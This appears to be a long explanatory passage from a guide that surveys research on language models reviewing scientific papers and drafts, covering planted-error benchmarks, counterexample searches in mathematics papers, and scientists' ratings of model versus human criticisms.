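These rates look much better than the one at GiveWell, where researchers thought only about 15% of a model's criticisms were worth looking into, but they measure something different. Zubeldia and colleagues counted a criticism against a system only if it was clearly false, so a correct complaint about a typo did not hurt its score. A model could do well on this test and still produce a list that a busy researcher would mostly ignore.

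Authors' judgements suggest that false positives are a real problem. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) let researchers try a review system on their own manuscripts and respond to individual comments. The researchers agreed with 92% of the strengths they responded to, but only 68% of the weaknesses. Some may have rejected valid criticism, so the 68% figure does not measure precision. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected votes from users of a public reviewing tool. Users cast 1.44 positive votes for every negative one, and complained most often about false positives and petty comments.

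The false-positive figures in Zubeldia and colleagues' study are also less certain than the detection rates. Without a list of known errors, the judge models' verdicts on general criticisms agreed only moderately, and no person checked them. The standard for mathematical criticisms was Skepthical's own mathematics module, which could have biased the results in Skepthical's favour.

### Flaws outside the test

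Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty, significance, missing controls and wrong interpretations of sound data out of their test. In the bus memo, their test would cover the clashing dates, the budget sum and the asthma citation, but not the missing chargers or the comparison between new electric buses and old diesel ones, which could do the most damage to the official's case.

The samples were also small, with 15 papers of at most 20 pages from each field. Every altered copy contained four errors, so a blatant one could have distracted a reviewer from a subtle one. The researchers found no sign that the severity of neighbouring errors mattered, but they had no copies with a single error for comparison.

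Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing judgement. They planted false claims, faulty reasoning and mistakes in experimental design, as well as mathematical errors, in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best reviewer was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, a free program from a University of Chicago group and unrelated to OpenAI's products. It found 71.6% of the errors, while GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 59.8%.

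OpenAIReview splits the paper into passages and reviews them one at a time. With each passage, the model receives the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. It can therefore detect that a conclusion on page 12 relies on an assumption ruled out on page 3, without processing the whole paper at once. Detection improved most for errors of this sort, with the rate for faulty reasoning rising from 36.8% to 68.4%. It improved less for small changes to equations, which a reader can often spot from the surrounding lines.

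A more elaborate design can also find fewer errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested another program, called "coarse", that assigns different sections of a paper to different agents and then filters their comments. With the cheap model Grok 4.1 Fast, it found 12.8% of the errors, compared with 31.4% for a single prompt and 52.6% for OpenAIReview.

### Does a model find the errors that matter?

Teo and colleagues measured an error's severity by how close it was to the paper's main claims. A language model mapped each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network. A main claim had a distance of zero, the evidence directly supporting it had a distance of one, and so on. The researchers then had a model contradict one point at each distance, which produced 1,164 altered versions of 257 machine-learning conference papers.

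Their own reviewer reads the main text once for an outline, once for detailed notes and possible problems, and once to write the review. Across four reviews of each paper, it found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Detection fell as errors got further from the main claims, which is the pattern a writer would want.

The first comparison favoured Teo and colleagues' three-stage reviewer because it ran on a Claude model while the older systems used OpenAI models. When the researchers gave one of the older systems the same Claude model, it improved considerably but remained well behind the three-stage reviewer. So both the model and the way it read the paper mattered, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

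The planted contradictions may have been too easy to notice. People who read 50 of them thought that 34% did not fit with the surrounding sentences. All the systems also did worse on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real mistakes.

Earlier tests gave much lower figures. Xi and colleagues had models insert 713 errors into papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, each intended to invalidate a central claim. The reviewer then listed the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 included the right passage in its top three in 19.2% of cases and in its top ten in 39.1%. The other four models did worse; Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 19.8% with ten guesses.

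In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, also published in 2025, Dycke and Gurevych planted logical errors in papers. As Xi and colleagues describe it, they measured whether the errors made a model's review focus more on the paper's soundness. A review could therefore indicate that something was wrong without identifying the error. *ProReviewer* (2026) reused 115 of these papers but required the review to list the error among the paper's weaknesses. On this stricter test, the best system found 27% of the errors.

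That system was built on a small model, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. Its failures are still informative, because the system sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. Saunders and colleagues similarly found that a model could detect flaws it didn't describe. A writer can ask for the full list of suspected problems as well as the final review, though the longer list will probably contain more false alarms.

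Human reviewers also miss many planted errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers put nine significant errors into clinical trial reports. Peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. The best models found a much larger share of the errors in their tests, but the papers and errors were different, and the peer reviewers were writing ordinary reviews rather than working through a checklist. None of the model tests described here gave the same altered papers to human experts, so they can't show whether models or experts would find more errors.

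### Pooling several reviewers

Reviewers with similar scores often find different errors. On astrophysics papers, Skepthical and Claude Code were the two best systems at finding citation errors, but the errors they found overlapped barely more than chance would predict. Nguyen and colleagues found that combining six models in OpenAIReview raised detection from 71.6% to 83.3%.

In Litvak's test on psychology papers, pooling all the systems' results raised the share of errors found from 71% to 93%. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, which supports asking a second model instead of repeating the first review. The commercial service Refine.ink found only 57% of the errors, but it found the most errors that no other system caught. It cost about $50 per paper, or $8.77 per error found, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

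Finding the extra errors requires much more reading. GPT-5.5's best run produced 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, or about 51 per paper. The 11 systems in Litvak's results produced 3,641 in total. A writer who pooled them all would have to sort through about 364 comments per paper, including duplicates, to find nine of the ten planted errors.

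## Real errors in mathematics and other papers

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which the author and sometimes a referee have already missed. Researchers have therefore also run reviewer models on unaltered papers.

### A search for counterexamples

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes one such search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians. He and four colleagues ran the search for MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. They searched papers from arXiv, where researchers post unrefereed work.

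OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and looked for *counterexamples*, specific cases that meet a theorem's conditions but break its conclusion. The next step was to verify each counterexample and grade its severity. Suppose a paper's theorem is that every whole number has a certain property. If it fails only for zero, and the author clearly meant positive numbers, that is an edge case. If it fails for even numbers and adding the word "odd" fixes it, the error is minor. If the paper's central claim needs reworking, the error is major.

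| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Major errors appeared in 39 papers in the first group and two of the 137 in the second. At the first group's rate, about eight of the 137 would have them, and chance would produce two or fewer about 1% of the time. The rate therefore probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain, because two cases in 137 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample is much too large to be chance.

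Gehrunger does not say in the post how the team picked papers within each period, or whether people or models verified the counterexamples. The figures also can't show how many errors the search missed.

### Did authors fix the errors first?

Gehrunger thinks errors probably fell because some authors had already checked their drafts with a model and corrected what it found. Many colleagues had told him they do this. Major errors fell by 75%, minor errors by 47% and edge cases by 22%. This pattern fits his explanation, since authors would presumably fix a false theorem before a pedantic gap in its wording.

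There is also evidence that such checks lead to corrections. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues describe offering authors a review by Google's tool before submission to two computer science conferences. At STOC, a theory conference, 11.6% of the 124 authors who answered a survey reported that the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4% of 733 respondents reported the same.

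It is less clear that enough mathematicians were checking their papers to explain so large a fall. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a model to collect the statements about AI use in all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. The share that disclosed any use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August, but the most common use was help with language and formatting. Only 164 of the 4,487 August papers (3.7%) disclosed using AI for formalisation or verification.

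If those were the only authors who checked their work, and they removed every error, the rate of major errors would have fallen only from 5.95% to 5.73%. Even if a check catches 90% of major errors, about 84% of the authors who would otherwise have posted a major error must have run a check for the rate to fall to 1.46%. If the true later rate was 4%, that share would be about 36%.

Some authors check their papers this way without disclosing it. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), a post on the website of Washington University's mathematics department, describes colleagues who use AI every day but hesitate to mention it in a paper for fear of being judged. But the practice began before August. Google's trial at STOC took place in November 2025, and in January the blog Computational Complexity (2026) was already advising authors to ask the best model they had for a critical review. If these checks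 caused the fall, errors should have declined gradually during 2026, but a comparison of two periods can't show whether they did.

There are several other possible explanations:

- Models may have written more of the recent arguments, and Gehrunger suggests that a model may have a harder time finding errors in them.
- Model-written arguments may contain fewer errors.
- The two groups may cover different subjects. Jin and colleagues found that AI contributed to the mathematics in 11.74% of combinatorics papers but only 2.21% of papers on partial differential equations. A counterexample is probably easier to construct in some fields than in others.
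- Authors may have removed mainly the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol would have found. OpenAI's models were the ones that authors in Jin and colleagues' study named most often, and models from one developer tend to share blind spots. The errors left in the papers would then be the ones that these models miss, and the search would exaggerate how much the papers had improved.

The last possibility also applies if Gehrunger's explanation is correct. Authors' own checks probably account for some of the fall, but the data don't show how much. A better test would be to run the same search on authors' drafts from before and after a check, preferably with a model from another developer.

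### Why a counterexample is easy to check

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a published machine-learning paper. The paper describes a way to summarise a network of numbered nodes, and its theorem states that two different networks never get the same summary. A reviewer model objected that one step of the proof did not follow. A reader has to work through the proof to judge that objection. Even if the objection is right, the theorem could still be true.

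A human reviewer then found a counterexample:

1. Take two networks, each with two unconnected nodes. The first has the numbers 0 and 2, and the second has 1 and 3.
2. The method gives each node a new number. The theorem allows any rule that never gives two different numbers the same result, so choose the rule that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.
3. The new numbers are 1 and 3 in the first network, and 0 and 2 in the second.
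4. The summary depends on all the old and new numbers together, in any order. For both networks these are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the summaries are identical.

The theorem is therefore false as stated, and a reader can confirm this in a minute without opening the proof.

Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, reports the same advantage in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) from using models to check a few dozen published papers. The models reported a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. Castillo-Ramirez could verify within minutes that a lemma fails for a particular number, whereas confirming that every proof in a paper is correct could take weeks.

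A vague complaint is almost worthless compared with a precise one. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Google's Gemma 3 answered yes for almost every article, and the answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. Precise complaints can also be wrong, and mathematical ones often were when Zubeldia and colleagues ran reviewers on unaltered papers. But a reader can quickly find this out if the complaint includes a case to test.

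Writers in other fields can also ask for criticisms that are specific enough to check. For example, a town official can check "Twelve buses at $400,000 each cost more than the $4.2 million budget" with one multiplication, whereas "The costs look optimistic" gives the official nothing to check.

Searching for counterexamples can expose a false theorem, but not a bad proof of a true one. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 in one of Castillo-Ramirez's own papers was wrong, though the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had noticed the same problem months earlier.

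A counterexample can also refute a claim the author never made. In December 2026, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* published translations of mathematics and computer science papers into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, the project covers about 28,000 papers and marks a key result as refuted in 1,109 records. But each refutation applies to the Lean version of the theorem. If the translation left out a condition, the original may be correct, so Google DeepMind warns that people still need to compare each formal statement with the paper.

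### Errors that authors had admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 papers in ten fields. The papers contained 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged; 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The errors included 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images and 18 sets of inconsistent data.

The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, with a precision of 6.1%. Most of the others scored close to zero. In four attempts, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once, but a writer would have had to sort through four lists.

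In calculating precision, Son and colleagues counted a criticism as false if it did not match one of the 91 listed errors, even if it identified a different mistake. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the resulting figure is not the share of criticisms that are true. The reported scores imply that o3 made roughly four criticisms per paper, while most papers had only one listed error. With that many criticisms, its precision would have been about 29% even if it had found all 91 errors.

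Still, many of the criticisms were wrong. Experts examined what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about two withdrawn papers and found only one real error that was missing from the benchmark, a wrong unit. In the mathematics paper, both models objected only to the one section that the actual error did not affect. In the materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was the concentration before mixing and the other was for the final mixture.

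Newer models do much better. Jayaram and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single request found 55.2% of them, and Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and searches the web to check for invented papers and theorems before combining the reports. In one paper, the single request accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

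These scores are not directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covers every type of error and comes from a stricter grader. o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs in at least one of four attempts. Jayaram and colleagues also give no count of false alarms on the SPOT papers. In their surveys, only 55.8% of the STOC authors and 64.8% of the ICML authors considered the tool's feedback mostly or entirely factual.

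A larger set of mathematical errors was harder to catch. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 arXiv papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. They tested two ways of checking the papers with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. In the first, the model read the whole paper at once. In the second, it rewrote the proofs as short blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and checked each block separately. The second method found more errors and raised fewer false alarms, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs.

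The blocks help because they show exactly what each step may assume. In one competition proof, an early step established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That assumption does not follow, because the set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 model-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed in detail. Checking blocks in a single run found 66% of the 24 errors, with 77% precision. Precision is more meaningful here than on SPOT because the referees had looked for every error, while an author's correction notice usually covers only one error.

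### Errors that nobody had reported

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker in which GPT-5 lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictions, and a second GPT-5 reviewer removes those it considers false. The researchers examined all 316 criticisms of 60 published machine-learning papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were small. People judged 86 of them substantive, meaning they could change a result, its interpretation or a typical reader's understanding. That is 27% of all the criticisms, and the figure may be high because the researchers had selected papers in which the checker reported at least one substantive mistake. The model labelled 62 of the 86 substantive, so a writer who read only the criticisms with that label would have missed the other 24.

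The people also saw the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Many of the false positives came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake.

In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. It also offered corrections for 207 confirmed mistakes, and people judged 157 of those corrections adequate. A writer who accepted all 207 would have made 50 inadequate changes in response to valid criticisms.

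Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues also ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them and an average of 4.7 per paper. Given the checker's precision, most of the reported mistakes were probably real, which suggests that SPOT's short lists of acknowledged errors leave out many smaller ones.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

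A model can expose an error without reviewing anything, by solving the same problem and getting a different answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each with an expert's answer. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

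Other physics tests contained similar errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 98 rejected questions from a set of 230 written by experts. It attributes 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grading and eight to the model.

A writer can use the same method by asking a second model to redo a calculation without seeing the draft's answer. If the two answers differ, the writer knows to check that calculation, but not which answer is wrong. The method needs a strong model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 27 of Chandra and colleagues' 50 problems, so most of its disagreements with the experts were its own mistakes. The method also misses any error that the writer and the model both make, because matching answers give the writer no reason to check.

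## Forty-five scientists rate each criticism of 82 papers

Much of a review concerns problems other than plain errors, such as a weak comparison or an overstated conclusion. Researchers first judged models' criticisms of this kind by comparing them with human reviews. Kim and colleagues later had scientists rate the criticisms directly.

### Overlap with human reviewers in 2023

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, made the first large comparison. They gave GPT-4 the text of 3,096 papers from 15 journals in the Nature family and 1,709 submissions to ICLR. GPT-4 outlined each paper's significance, the reasons to accept or reject it, and possible improvements. A program then listed the points in each review and looked for points that two reviews shared.

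| Share of a reviewer's points that also appear in | Nature journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's points: one human's review | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| One human's points: another human's review | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4's points: any human's review | 57.55% | 77.18% |

After an adjustment for the number of comments, GPT-4 therefore overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as a second human did. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had four people compare the reviews of 400 Nature-family papers as a check for the journal version of *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, and found similar overlap rates of 28% and 25%.

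Most of the GPT-4 comments that matched a human reviewer's were specific to the paper. When Liang and colleagues swapped GPT-4's reviews between papers from the same journal and subject category, overlap with an individual human reviewer fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. GPT-4 was also more likely to raise a point if several people had raised it. It found 11% of the points that only one human reviewer made and 32% of those that three or more made.

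But GPT-4 and the human reviewers focused on different issues. On ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as people did, and on novelty less than a tenth as often. It tended to request tests on more datasets, while people more often requested experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether that part matters.

A criticism that two reviewers share can still be wrong or trivial. In Kim and colleagues' study, the models' criticisms were only slightly more likely to be rated correct when a human had made the same criticism (84.4%) than when none had (81.8%), and chance could explain the difference.

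### Three questions about each criticism

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers whose human reviews were public, along with the version the reviewers saw. *Nature Communications* published 73 of them, and the fields ranged from astronomy to neurology. The reviewer models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and they could also read source code for 74% of the papers. After the researchers split the human reviews into separate criticisms, there were 2,960 to rate.

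The 45 scientists rated criticisms of papers close to their own specialities. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. They had to call it incorrect if any part of its main point was wrong or unclear. They could rate a correct criticism "significant" if it would help improve the paper, "marginally significant" if it concerned matters such as typos, or "not significant" if the review would be better without it.

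A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two raters agreed on evidence 88.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed on correctness and far more often than on significance.

The high agreement on correctness mostly reflects criticisms that both scientists accepted. Both accepted 743, both rejected 36, and they disagreed about the other 129. So of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist thought were wrong, both thought so for only 22%. Agreement beyond chance was higher for the models' criticisms (Cohen's kappa of 0.47) than for the human reviewers' (0.12).

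The scientists also knew which reviews came from models, which could have made them either stricter or more generous.

### Less often correct, more often useful

For each paper, the scientist also named the best and worst human reviewer. The table shows averages across papers. Significance is scored from 0 to 2, only for correct criticisms. The last column is the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported.

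| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but also a larger share of good ones. The number of criticisms left out of every 100 after each question shows how both can be true. These figures pool all the papers, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

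| Of every 100 criticisms | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94 | 87 |
| Correct and significant | 50 | 59 |
| Correct, significant and well supported | 48 | 59 |

The human had seven more correct criticisms than GPT-5.2, but 44 of the human's correct criticisms were minor or not worth making, compared with 28 of GPT-5.2's. Taking evidence into account made little further difference for either reviewer.

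The instructions probably explain part of this. Kim and colleagues limited each model to five criticisms and told it to include only significant problems. Human reviewers had no limit and often added typos and small requests. The researchers say the limit held the models to a stricter standard, but it also encourages a reviewer to leave out minor points, which raises the share of good criticisms.

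The top-rated humans still made more good criticisms in total. The scientists gave full marks to the humans' criticisms 544 times and to GPT-5.2's 259 times. A writer with little time would get more from each item on GPT-5.2's list, but one who wants to find as many problems as possible would learn more from the humans.

Only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human was statistically significant, but all three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human on the combined measure. CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, a summary from the same project, reports that the scientists judged GPT-5.2's review as a whole at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers.

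The models may have benefited from hindsight, which they would not have when reviewing a new draft. The papers came out between 2020 and 2025, and their reviews were public, so some of this material could have been in the models' training data. Blocking the publisher's websites would not remove it. In nine comments, scientists objected that a model had relied on evidence published after the paper under review.

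### Models repeat each other

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper, which gave 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 judged whether the criticisms in each pair were the same objection to the same part of the paper. Its judgements matched human labels on 92.7% of 164 pairs, and the researchers adjusted the results for its errors.

| Reviewers | Pairs making the same criticism | Share of one human's criticisms that the other reviewer raised |
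|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% | 25.8% |
| A human and a model | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Two different models | 20.9% | not applicable |

The two columns differ because most pairs cannot match, even when reviewers agree about several problems. Suppose two people each make eight criticisms of the bus memo and have two in common. Each has raised a quarter of the other's points, but only two of the 64 possible pairs (3%) match.

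Short lists raise the share of matching pairs, which explains some of the gap between models and people. If two models each make four criticisms and have one in common, one of the 16 possible pairs matches, or 6%. But 21% of 16 pairs is more than three matches, so the models' criticisms still overlapped far more than people's did.

For example, one paper added deaths from extreme temperatures to deaths from COVID-19 to estimate their combined toll. All three models objected that the two causes were not independent, since the pandemic could also have changed how many people died from heat or cold. The objection was reasonable, but repeating it gave the authors nothing new to consider. This overlap also makes agreement between models weak evidence that a comment is important, which matters for tools like Wu's that rank comments partly by how many reviewers raised them.

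Together, the three models criticised 83.0% of the parts of papers that human reviewers had criticised, but raised only 46.3% of the reviewers' criticisms. They raised 59.2% of the human criticisms that scientists had rated good on all three questions, so a writer who replaced the human reviewers with these models would have missed about four in ten of those.

About 26% of the models' criticisms raised points that no human had, though the true figure could be from 16% to 35%. Scientists rated 48.1% of these new criticisms good on all three questions. Roughly one in eight of the models' criticisms was therefore both new and good, or about one for every two model reviews.

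Kim and colleagues then combined the reviews of 53 papers into panels of different kinds. They counted the good criticisms that only one member of the panel raised.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Good criticisms raised by one member only |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one model | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| One human, two models | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Three models | 12.7 | 1.8 |

Replacing one of the three human reviewers with a model kept the number of distinct good criticisms the same and left less to read. Replacing all three with models roughly halved that number. The count excludes good criticisms that two reviewers shared, so it understates how much useful feedback the three models gave. Still, it suggests that a writer who already has one model's review would gain more from a human reader than from a second model.

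### What the scientists praised and complained about

The scientists could also comment on the reviews. Kim and colleagues found 392 comments that described a specific strength or weakness of the models, 132 on strengths and 260 on weaknesses. The table shows the most common kinds.

| Weakness | Comments | Strength | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the field's norms | 54 | Checks statistics and methods | 45 |
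| Too harsh or outside the paper's scope | 46 | Reads the source code | 28 |
| Says something is missing when it is there | 37 | Knows specialist technical points | 27 |
| Repeats the other models | 28 | Compares different sections | 15 |

The scientists wrote about twice as many comments on the criticisms' weaknesses as on their strengths. This does not mean that most of the criticisms were bad, because comments were optional and the scientists may have felt more need to explain a complaint than their approval.

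### Field norms and inflated severity

GPT-5.2 reviewed a particle-physics paper from CERN and objected that outsiders could not reproduce the analysis. The authors had fixed some parameters using simulations but had not published the values. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the values were missing, but called the objection irrelevant because CERN keeps such material internally and does not normally expect authors to release it.

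The criticism was therefore factually correct, but GPT-5.2 treated an accepted practice as a serious gap. Claude did something similar with an ecology paper that predicted how farming would affect biodiversity worldwide. Claude criticised the paper because the main factors in its models explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The scientist replied that explaining 36% was "impressive" in ecology, where many other influences affect the data.

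A field's norms can also be bad, so some of the 54 comments do not show that the model was wrong. One scientist wrote that a practice was "Unfortunately, still common for physics community." Another dismissed a complaint about statistics partly because machine-learning researchers no longer care much about statistical rigour. Kim and colleagues counted both as cases where the model ignored the field's norms, but an outsider's objection to a weak standard can be valuable.

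A writer can usually ignore the objection if the readers are specialists who accept the practice, but if they include outsiders, a sentence explaining the practice may answer it. In the bus memo, a transport planner might know why the region assumes that a bus lasts 12 years, but a councillor might ask the question in the model's review.

Models also overstated how serious some problems were by asking for things that authors could not provide. One paper used maps of gene activity in healthy brains to study psychiatric and neurological disorders. Claude objected that these disorders can change gene activity. The scientist accepted the point but did not think the authors could fix the problem. Kim and colleagues note that no comparable map exists for patients. The authors could mention the limitation, but Claude had presented it as a threat to the paper's validity.

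A writer can therefore judge a criticism separately from its proposed fix. The criticism may deserve a caveat even when the proposed new experiment is impossible.

### Overlooking what the paper contains

Claude also reviewed a paper that predicted air pollution in China. It said the authors had not corrected for their climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted areas. But the paper did correct for this. The scientist pointed to eight lines and an equation that adjusted the predictions using pollution measurements from 2012 to 2017.

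The general point about climate models was right, which made the false claim about the paper more convincing. A reader who knew the subject but had not read the methods section closely might have believed the claim.

Kim and colleagues blame the amount of material. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, and details can disappear. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it does not explain every case. One of Gemini's criticisms was that a paper on a powerful brain scanner did not describe its imaging methods. The description was at the start of the methods section but had no heading of its own, and the scientist who rated this criticism thought that was why Gemini missed it.

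The prompt already told the models to check every criticism before including it, but they still made these mistakes. A more specific instruction might help, such as asking the model to search the whole draft for anything it plans to call missing and list the terms it searched for. The writer should also search the draft, which usually takes less than a minute.

A passage that a reviewer overlooks may still need work. If a model misses a paragraph because it has no heading, a hurried reader could miss it too.

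### Statistics, code and consistency

The models were most useful for checks that take people a long time. One paper described a wireless health-monitoring patch that took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini opened the patch's code and found an instruction to wait half a second in each cycle, which allows only about two readings a second.

The scientist said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that the paper's core data were wrong if the code was right. A comment in the code suggested that the authors had added the delay because the connection could not carry data any faster. They may have used different code for the experiment, but they would need to explain the difference.

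In another paper, the authors trained a program to predict which proteins interact. Gemini found that the code added the program's guesses about the test cases to the network it learned from, then scored the program on those same cases. This is *data leakage*, where information from a test gets into the training and can make the results look better than they are. The scientist confirmed the problem by reading the code. GPT-5.2 found that the code also wrongly used the test results to choose the best version of the program.

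The statistical criticisms included one that all the human reviewers had missed. The paper on temperature and COVID-19 compared about 12 heatwaves before the pandemic with 10 during it. Claude warned that a statistical test on so few events might be unreliable. The scientist agreed and pointed out a more serious problem that Claude had missed, which was that the test treated regions affected by the same heatwave as independent.

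GPT-5.2 also found that a physics paper's main equation did not match the algorithm printed elsewhere in it, and used the source code to show why the difference mattered. The scientist was impressed and said they rarely made such checks because they take time.

The models showed some specialist knowledge. When an optics paper claimed to transmit "arbitrary optical fields", GPT-5.2 objected that the experiment had recovered only simple patterns of brightness. The scientist rating this criticism called it a good catch. A model can therefore apply the meaning of a technical term correctly but still fail to recognise which shortcuts the field accepts.

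These strengths depend on what the writer gives the reviewer model. Gemini could not have found the half-second delay from the paper alone. The town official should likewise give the model the spreadsheet behind the memo, including its formulas, so that it can check whether the calculation matches the memo's description.

### Replacing the scientists with a judge model

The scientists' ratings took too long to repeat for every new model, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, an automatic test that uses 78 of the papers. A judge model decides which criticisms count towards precision, instead of the scientists. Recall is the share of good human criticisms that the reviewer also raises.

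| Reviewer model | Most criticisms allowed | Average made | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4.1 | 88.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 3.3 | 59.6% | 13.9% |

The precision figures are probably too high. The judge model accepted 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, but the scientists had rated only 60.0% good on all three questions. The benchmark used a slightly later version of the reviewing software and four fewer papers, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

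Kim and colleagues compared the judge models' ratings with the scientists'. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with a scientist 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than a second scientist did. On significance, the three judge models they tested agreed with each other 85% to 89% of the time but with the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time, so the models seem to share a standard that differs from the scientists'.

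GPT-5.4's mistakes as a judge also tended to favour criticisms written by models. It accepted 13 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, and models had written ten of them. One was Claude's false claim about the air-pollution paper. GPT-5.4 also rejected 41 criticisms that both scientists had accepted, often because the paper answered part of the concern. These included Gemini's objection to the health-monitoring patch, which GPT-5.4 dismissed because the authors might have used different code.

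A writer who uses a second model to filter criticisms may therefore lose some of the best ones. When GPT-5.4 filtered the reviews from panels of two humans and one model, criticisms that fell short on at least one question dropped from 11.5 to 4.7 per paper, but distinct good criticisms also dropped, from 3.9 to 2.2.

Half of the papers had eight or more good human criticisms, so a list of five would usually miss several of them even if every item were good. Raising the limit to 15 increased GPT-5.4's recall from 26.6% to 42.3%. Its precision did not fall, though the lenient judge may have missed some decline in quality. The prompt allowed GPT-5.4 to stop early, so it made an average of only 7.4 criticisms instead of padding the list. GiveWell, by contrast, had asked for a final list of 15. A writer can set a high maximum and no minimum, and tell the model that an empty list is acceptable.

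## Judging whether research is new and worth doing

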